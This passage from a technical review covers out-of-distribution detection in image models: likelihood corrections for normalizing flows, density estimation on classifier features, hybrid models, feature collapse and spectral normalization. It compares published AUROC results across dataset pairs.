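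The test also relies on more than the flow's density. Rotating the latent space leaves a standard Gaussian unchanged, so adding a fixed rotation after the flow doesn't change the likelihood of any image. But a random rotation would scramble the pattern of a digit into something close to independent noise, and both statistics could then miss the digit unless its latent vector had an unusual length. SITN works because trained flows tend to preserve the layout of the picture, as Kirichenko and colleagues had seen in coupling flows. SITN could be applied to a residual flow, which has the same Gaussian base, but Bomatter and colleagues tested only continuous flows.

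### Adding noise according to similarity

Noise lowers an image's likelihood, so adding it only to unfamiliar images would correct the ranking. A detector does not know in advance which images are unfamiliar, but Kim and Yoon estimate this with a second network, a ResNet-152 classifier pretrained on ImageNet. They store its features for every training image and compute the similarity λ between a new image's features and the closest stored ones, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. They then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation

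σ = 0.4 (1 − λ)

to the image and use the negative log-likelihood of the noisy image as the OOD score. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an image with λ = 0.95 receives noise of 0.02, and one with λ = 0.80 receives noise of 0.08. The flow needs no further training.

With a Residual Flow trained on CIFAR-10, this method reached an AUROC of 0.992 against SVHN, compared with 0.026 for the likelihood alone. But λ without the flow reached 0.995. In another version, Kim and Yoon discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise, whose strength still depended on λ, and the AUROC was 0.994. The flow's likelihood for pure noise falls as the noise gets stronger, so this version converts λ into a likelihood and ranks the images in nearly the same order.

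The flow therefore contributed almost nothing on this pair. The full method beat λ on only one of the study's ten pairs, by 0.0003. Kim and Yoon present the result as evidence that the spread of a distribution determines the order of the likelihoods more than the content of its images does. They do not claim that their method is better than similarity alone.

They also tested whether the flow helps when the similarity is less informative. They replaced the λ computed from the images with random values, drawn with a mean of 0.65 for familiar images and 0.60 for unfamiliar ones and a standard deviation of 0.05 for both. These values alone gave an AUROC of about 0.76. With SVHN as the familiar collection, the full method raised it to 0.816 against CIFAR-10, 0.819 against CIFAR-100 and 0.785 against CelebA. Since the random λ contained no other information about the images, the improvement must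 have come from the flow.

On these three pairs, the Residual Flow's uncorrected likelihood already had AUROCs above 0.99, so adding noise according to a weak similarity made detection much worse than using the likelihood alone. The controlled test is limited because it included no pairs on which the likelihood ranks images the wrong way round. On such pairs, the flow's own contribution would probably counteract the similarity.

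### What each score needs and where it fails

The scores differ in what they require beyond one trained density model and its training data:

| Score | Extra training | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality | None | Held-out familiar images for the threshold |
| Density of states | None | None |
| Likelihood ratio | A background model | Real or simulated OOD data for tuning |
| Complexity correction | None | A lossless compressor |
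| WAIC | Four more models | None |
| Likelihood regret | Some for every input | None |
| SITN | None | Held-out familiar images for calibration |
| Noise by similarity | None | A pretrained classifier and stored features |

Kim and Yoon compared several of these scores on the same Residual Flows. "Latent length" in the table below is the typicality test applied to the latent vector, with the score |√d − ‖z‖|. The AUROCs were:

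| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Likelihood | Typicality | Latent length | Complexity (PNG) | Likelihood ratio | Noise by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.887 | 0.934 | 0.794 | 0.851 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.878 | 0.923 | 0.733 | 0.795 | 0.936 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.949 | 0.941 | 0.800 | 0.446 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.363 | 0.378 | 0.625 | 0.702 | 0.983 |
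| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.207 | 0.881 | 0.972 | 0.921 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.989 | 0.942 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.608 | 0.597 | 0.574 | 0.183 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.006 | 0.341 | 0.087 | 1.000 |

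All four corrections that use only density models or a compressor greatly improve on the likelihood for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but each does worse than the likelihood on at least one other pair. The likelihood ratio scores 0.851 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.183 on CelebA against CIFAR-10. For digits against clothing, where the likelihood works well, the ratio and the latent length almost completely reverse the ranking. Kim and Yoon used the same 20% noise for every background model, so tuning might have helped the ratio, but a user who does not know which unfamiliar inputs to expect could not tune it for them.

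The failures also depend on the model. On SVHN against CIFAR-10, the likelihood ratio scored 0.964 with the Residual Flow but 0.108 with Glow. The complexity correction, with PNG, scored 0.974 for CelebA against SVHN with Kim and Yoon's Glow, 0.800 with their Residual Flow and 0.077 with Bomatter and colleagues' continuous flow. Differences in how the groups prepared the images or scaled the scores may account for part of this gap, so a single published figure is a poor guide to how a correction will work with another model.

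### Choosing a score on known test pairs

CIFAR-10 against SVHN is the best-known failure of the likelihood, so most proposals report a result for it. Anyone who designs a score for this pair already knows that the unfamiliar SVHN images have the higher likelihoods. With the Residual Flow, reversing the likelihood's sign would beat all four corrections on this pair, but that rule fails when SVHN is the familiar collection. A good result on one pair, tested in one direction, is therefore weak evidence that a score measures familiarity.

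Choosing among existing scores carries the same risk. Someone who compared the four corrections on CIFAR-10 against SVHN would choose the latent length, which reaches 0.934 there but only 0.207 for clothing against digits and 0.006 for digits against clothing. Choosing a score's settings can carry a similar risk. Kim and Yoon examined the effect of their noise strength on the evaluation pairs, although they used one value for all ten pairs with the Residual Flow and found that results varied little around it.

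Image preparation can affect a comparison as much as the score does. CelebA images are larger than CIFAR-10 images, so researchers must resize one set to match the other. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images blurs them, and a detector can then use the blur to tell the sets apart. Bomatter and colleagues cite a diffusion-based detector whose AUROC on this pair fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers shrank the CelebA images instead. Bomatter and colleagues also shrank the CelebA images in their own tests, which makes their AUROC of 0.671 more credible than many higher figures.

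Testing each pair in both directions and reporting the worst result would reveal many of these failures. But Zhang and colleagues proved that every score does no better than chance against some alternative, so good results on any list of pairs cannot show that a score works in general. The pairs need to resemble the unfamiliar inputs the system will receive.

Ren and colleagues built such a test from the DNA of bacteria. They trained their model on short fragments from ten genera discovered before 2011, tuned the background model on 60 genera discovered between 2011 and 2016, and tested the method on 60 others discovered later. The likelihood was a weak signal here because it depended heavily on how often the bases G and C occurred, much as image likelihoods depend on smoothness. The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755, while the same method reached 0.931 and 0.994 on images. The score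 is lower for bacteria partly because the new genera are close relatives of the familiar ones, but such a classifier would also have to recognize newly discovered relatives in use.

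## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a classifier's features

In Kim and Yoon's experiments, a pretrained classifier's features were enough to tell house numbers from photographs, and the flow added almost nothing. Features are the numbers a classifier computes inside its network, usually in the layer just before the one that scores each label. Training gives images of the same class similar features even when their backgrounds or lighting differ, so features reflect what an image shows more than pixels do. Many detectors therefore apply Bishop's rule to the features h = φ(x), where φ is the classifier without its last layer, and set a threshold on p(h) instead of p(x).

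### Gaussians and flows on features

A detector that Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018 describes each class by a Gaussian in feature space. Its OOD score is

M(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average feature vector of class c and Σ is a covariance matrix that all classes share. M is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, which counts distance in standard deviations. If the features of a class have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 0.5 counts as 0.5 in the first direction and as 5 in the second.

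Zisselman and Tamar (2020), in *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection*, replaced the Gaussians with flows. They first showed that fitting a linear flow by maximum likelihood gives a Gaussian with the data's mean and covariance. They then added ten coupling blocks after the linear map and initialized the last weights in each block to zero, so the blocks change nothing at first. Detection therefore starts at the Gaussian's level, and in their test it improved steadily with training, while an ordinary flow started lower and improved erratically.

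This design is called a residual flow because it learns what the Gaussian does not capture. Unlike the Residual Flow of Chen and colleagues, it has no contractive blocks or trace series.

Each class has its own flow at each of several layers, which for CIFAR-100 means hundreds of flows that each learn from about 400 images. The detector changes the image slightly to raise its density and then takes a weighted sum of the layers' scores. Zisselman and Tamar tuned the weights and the size of the change in two ways. One used 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar images. The other replaced the unfamiliar images with adversarial ones, which are familiar images with small changes that mislead the classifier. With a residual network as the classifier, the AUROCs were:

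| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Gaussian, OOD tuning | Flow, OOD tuning | Gaussian, adversarial tuning | Flow, adversarial tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.932 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.769 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN (scenes) | 0.982 | 0.990 | 0.662 | 0.872 |

When unfamiliar images were available for tuning, the flow improved the AUROC by less than 0.01. Without them, which is the more realistic setting, both methods did worse, but the flow's performance dropped much less.

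Some of the difference the flow detects probably has little to do with what the images show. A flow on the first layer's features alone reached 0.984 for CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet, and the first layer of an image classifier mostly responds to edges and colours. The two datasets must differ in these low-level properties, perhaps partly because their makers resized the images differently.

Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, tried a much simpler design. They fit one Glow to the penultimate features of a finished classifier, without labels or unfamiliar images, and train it for a single pass through the data. The table compares it with the classifier's highest label probability and with the energy score, which is computed from the raw label scores:

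| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Label probability | Energy | Flow on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.886 | 0.871 | 0.961 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.906 | 0.946 | 0.932 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.859 | 0.884 | 0.859 |
| ImageNet | Textures | 0.805 | 0.868 | 0.982 |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist (wildlife) | 0.884 | 0.906 | 0.818 |
| ImageNet | SUN (scenes) | 0.816 | 0.866 | 0.786 |
| ImageNet | Places (scenes) | 0.805 | 0.840 | 0.725 |

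The flow did best on house numbers and textures, which look unlike the training images. On the last three collections, which hold ordinary photographs of unfamiliar things, it did worse than the label probability, which doesn't require a density estimate. The flow's AUROC against iNaturalist rose to 0.922 when the features came from a transformer instead of a residual network.

Longer training made detection worse. In one run the AUROC fell from 0.961 after the first pass to 0.844 after a thousand passes, because the likelihood of unfamiliar images rose along with that of familiar ones. The decline began long before the fit to held-out familiar images got worse, so ordinary overfitting does not explain it. As with pixels, detection got worse as the density model improved. Cook and colleagues also found that the type of flow made little difference, so a residual flow's better density estimates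 would probably not help much here.

They scale every feature vector to length 1 before fitting the flow. The length mostly reflects the classifier's confidence, and without this step a clear picture of a cat could get a low density because its feature vector is unusually long. Scaled vectors lie on the surface of a sphere, which has no volume, so a flow can raise its density there without limit. This may be one reason further training didn't help.

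### Training the density and the features together

These detectors leave the classifier as it is. In *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) instead trained a classifier and a density model together on shared features. Their model, OpenHybrid, passes an image through an encoder and sends the result to both a classifier and the Residual Flow of Chen and colleagues. Unlike in the earlier hybrid model, the flow receives only features, and the researchers report that unfamiliar images did not get higher likelihoods than familiar ones in any of their experiments.

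In *Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao and Zhang (2022) rescaled the encoder's weights with spectral normalization, the same method that makes an i-ResNet invertible. They argued that this keeps the encoder from changing volumes much, so that p(h) is close to p(x). They reported an AUROC of 1.000 for CIFAR-10 against both SVHN and CIFAR-100 in each of ten runs. Without spectral normalization, the average was 0.998 against SVHN and 0.951 against CIFAR-100.

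Nobody has reproduced the perfect scores. Cao and Zhang did not publish their code, so Schlumbom rebuilt the model in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Hybrid Models* (2024) and searched widely over its settings. In the best version trained on CIFAR-10, the density scored 0.974 against SVHN and 0.906 against CIFAR-100, compared with 0.947 and 0.864 for the same network's highest label probability. When the model was trained on CIFAR-100, the density did worse than the label probability against SVHN, scoring 0.623 compared with 0.801.

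Schlumbom and Frank (2025), in *Revisiting Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, conclude that a perfect result is impossible on the CIFAR-10 benchmark. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets share a photograph of a van, labeled a car in one and a bus in the other, and any score must give both copies the same value. But this tie affects only one of 100 million image pairs, so the AUROC could still round to 1.000. The failed reproduction is better evidence against the claim, although a detail missing from the published description could also have caused the failure.

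In joint training, the encoder can raise the density of its features just by making them smaller, a flaw that density estimation on pixels avoids because pixels are fixed. Halving all 640 features of the network that Cao and Zhang used multiplies the density by 2⁶⁴⁰, which adds 444 nats to every image's log-likelihood. This greatly improves the training objective without changing the ranking of the images.

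Schlumbom found that the outcome depended sharply on λ, the weight of the density term. After 40 epochs, a model with λ = 0.00359 had an AUROC of 0.946 against SVHN. With λ only 2% larger, the AUROC was 0.549, and the flow's log-determinant had risen from about 0 to 1,113. At still larger weights, the features of all images clustered around a single point. Cao and Zhang's published value of 0.06 is far above this threshold and gave results close to chance. The discrepancy may come from a difference in units. OpenHybrid measures the density loss in bits per feature, and if Cao and Zhang did the same, their 0.06 would correspond to 0.00014 per nat, which is below the threshold.

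The claim that p(h) is close to p(x) also failed a direct test. For two crescent-shaped clusters of points in a plane, Schlumbom treated p(h) as a density over the inputs and found that it integrated to about 0.4 instead of 1. A much stricter limit on the weights brought the total to 0.995 but reduced accuracy from 100% to 91%.

### Feature collapse

Features can also lose information without a density term. Classification training rewards a network only for separating the listed classes, so the network may discard any information that doesn't help with this. A network that sorts red squares from blue squares needs to record only the colour, so it may give a red circle the same features as a red square. Researchers call it feature collapse when clearly different inputs have nearly the same features.

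When features collapse, so that φ(x) = φ(x′) for two different inputs, every score computed from the features is the same for x and x′, whether it comes from a Gaussian, a flow or the distance to the nearest training example. A more flexible density model cannot recover the information that the encoder has discarded. *Position*, a paper critical of detectors that rely on supervised classifiers, gives the example of a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs. The network may confidently misclassify an aeroplane that has one of the features that distinguish the two animals.

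In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues made such losses visible with an invertible classifier, which outputs as many numbers as the image contains but uses only a few as label scores. They combined the label scores of one image with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second image but had exactly the label scores of the first. Excessive invariance means that the classifier's decision ignores changes that a person would consider decisive.

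Invertibility therefore does not prevent the problem. The network keeps all the information about the image, but the classifier need not use most of it. A density over all the outputs would include the unused part, but it would amount to a density over pixels in other coordinates, so the likelihood paradox would return.

Some invariance is desirable. For example, an animal classifier should ignore the weather. Cao and Zhang point out that the labels determine which differences matter. If the training images are coloured digits, a digit in a new colour is familiar when the labels are "1", "2" and "3", but unfamiliar when they are "red" and "blue". A detector has to remain sensitive to differences that it did not need to predict the training labels, and the labels alone are not enough to identify all of them.

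### Spectral normalization without a likelihood

The i-ResNet's limits on the weights of its residual blocks have outlasted its use as a density model. When g has a Lipschitz constant L below 1, a block multiplies the distance between two inputs by a factor between 1 − L and 1 + L. The lower bound prevents different inputs from collapsing to the same features, and the upper bound keeps similar inputs close together. Several methods limit the weights for these reasons without computing a log-determinant. They are called single-pass methods because, unlike an ensemble, they run one network once per input.

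Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) proposed SNGP, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. It applies spectral normalization to a residual classifier and replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. In a Gaussian process, what the model learns from one input affects its prediction for another according to their similarity, here

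k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2)

This is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for distant ones. In the simpler case of regression with a noise variance of 1, suppose that 99 training examples all have the same features. At a distance r from them, the variance of the model's estimate is 1 − 0.99 exp(−r²). It is 0.01 at the training examples, 0.64 at a distance of 1 and nearly 1 at a distance of 3. This variance is small only near training examples, unlike the extra variance in the Bayesian hybrid model.

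An exact Gaussian process for 50,000 images would need a table of 2.5 billion similarities. SNGP approximates the similarity with D random waves,

Φ(h) = √(2/D) cos(Wh + b)

where W and b are random and stay fixed. The product Φ(h)·Φ(h′) is close to k(h, h′), so a Bayesian linear classifier on Φ(h) behaves much like a Gaussian process. A larger variance moves the label probabilities closer together, which makes the prediction less confident.

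Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, keeps the ordinary last layer. After training a classifier with spectral normalization, they fit one Gaussian to the features of each class and add them up:

p(h) = Σ_c π_c N(h; μ_c, Σ_c)

π_c is the share of training images in class c. Each class has its own covariance matrix Σ_c, unlike in Lee and colleagues' detector. The fit takes one pass over the training data and needs no unfamiliar images. Because the fit happens after training, the encoder cannot raise the density by shrinking its features. But estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class takes a lot of data. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, too few to determine a covariance matrix for 640 features, so the method needs a small correction to give a density on that dataset.

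### The coefficients and the guarantee

The lower limit on distances requires L to be below 1, and an i-ResNet ensures this by keeping each layer's coefficient c below 1. Liu and colleagues chose c = 6 for the wide residual networks in their image experiments, and Cao and Zhang copied this value. The published code for DDU uses c = 3 by default. A block in these networks has two convolutional layers, so c = 3 allows L to reach 9 and c = 6 allows it to reach 36, before counting the normalization layers between them.

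Neither setting satisfies the invertibility condition. Both allow g(x) = −x, which makes a block map every input to zero. With c above 1, spectral normalization still limits how much a network can stretch distances, but it no longer limits how much the network can shrink them.

Cao and Zhang justify the loose limit by saying that a single step of power iteration greatly overestimates the spectral norm of a convolution. But power iteration can only underestimate the norm, so the true stretch may be even larger than c.

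A coefficient of 6 may have almost no effect. When Schlumbom varied c in the rebuilt hybrid model, the flow's log-determinant was about the same for every value from 4 upwards as with no limit. Removing the limit did not cause the unstable results that Cao and Zhang had reported. Accuracy fell quickly below c = 2, and detection was best with c around 2.5 or 3. A stricter limit need not reduce accuracy so much in a network designed for it, since the i-ResNet lost almost none at c = 0.9.

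Even with c = 0.9, the guarantee is nearly empty for a deep network. With three layers, L can reach 0.729, so a block is only sure to keep 0.271 of any distance. Over the 54 blocks of a 164-layer i-ResNet, the guaranteed minimum is

0.271⁵⁴ ≈ 2 × 10⁻³¹

Two inputs could satisfy this bound and still have features that a computer cannot tell apart. With c = 0.5, the minimum is 0.0007. To guarantee that a tenth of every distance is preserved, c would have to be about 0.35, and the i-ResNet's accuracy had already fallen clearly at 0.5.

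The bound describes the worst case, in which every block shrinks the same direction as much as it can. *Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection Supplementary Material* (2022) argues that this is unlikely and instead estimates an average, treating each block's factor as an independent random number. For ten blocks with L = 0.1 and data that vary in three directions, it predicts that volumes change by a factor of only about 1.14. This is a reasonable guess for typical inputs, but feature collapse concerns exceptional ones, and an average is weak evidence about whether some unfamiliar image gets nearly the same features as a familiar one.

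The wide residual network also reduces 3,072 pixel values to 640 features, and any continuous map that does this must give some different images the same features. Smith and colleagues (2021), whom Schlumbom cites, likewise argue that a network can preserve distances only if it preserves the number of dimensions. Cao and Zhang assume that the data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions, on which the network could preserve distances, but unfamiliar images need not lie on that surface.

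Cao and Zhang note that a network that kept all distances would only rotate its input, and its features would be no better for detection than the pixels. A useful network has to discard some differences between images, and a limit on distances cannot determine which differences to keep.

### Comparisons with ensembles and simple distances

Cao and Zhang also tested several other methods, all with the same wide residual network and CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection. DUQ, an earlier single-pass method, learns a central point for each class and uses the distance to the nearest one as its score. The last column gives the time per test image in milliseconds:

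| Method | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.923 | 0.868 | 0.62 |
| With spectral normalization only | 0.956 | 0.872 | 0.65 |
| DUQ | 0.972 | 0.908 | 1.14 |
| SNGP | 0.978 | 0.916 | 0.82 |
| Ensemble of ten classifiers | 0.980 | 0.921 | 6.33 |

SNGP nearly matched the ensemble in about an eighth of the time. Spectral normalization alone improved detection of house numbers but made almost no difference for CIFAR-100, whose images resemble the familiar ones in style. Most of SNGP's advantage there seems to come from its output layer. The ensemble also classified images slightly more accurately, at 96.7% compared with 96.0% for SNGP.

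Postels, Segu and colleagues examined single-pass methods in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021). They found that these methods detect OOD data well but are poorly calibrated when the data change gradually, so their reported uncertainty does not reliably indicate how often their predictions are wrong. They also questioned whether the limits on distances are the reason the methods detect OOD data well.

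Mukhoti and colleagues' Dirty-MNIST experiment offers some support for the limits. The feature densities of digits and clothing hardly overlapped in a spectrally normalized residual network, but overlapped a good deal in two older networks that had neither residual blocks nor spectral normalization. However, this comparison changes both the architecture and the limit. Residual connections may be enough by themselves, since a block passes its input on unless g cancels it.

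Simple distances between features remain competitive in recent work. *COMBOOD* (2026) combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance to the nearest training examples, and needs neither a flow nor a limit on the network's weights. It reports better results than earlier detectors on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, both for unfamiliar images that resemble the training classes and for those that do not. The computation it requires grows only in proportion to the number of features.

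*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) reports that projecting features onto their main directions of variation improves several detectors. It also reports that scores based on the distance to a class average work best when the unfamiliar data differ strongly from the training data. It explains this using neural collapse, the tendency of each class's features to gather tightly around their average late in training. Neural collapse can help detection because an unfamiliar input whose features fall between the tight clusters is easy to notice. If the features fall inside a cluster, which is a case of feature collapse, the distance cannot reveal that the input is unfamiliar.

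Benchmark results may not carry over to unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the training data. Schlumbom trained the hybrid model on four species of stink bug found in New Zealand and tested it on two similar-looking foreign species, one of which is a serious agricultural pest. The model detected unfamiliar inputs much less well than it did on the standard image collections.
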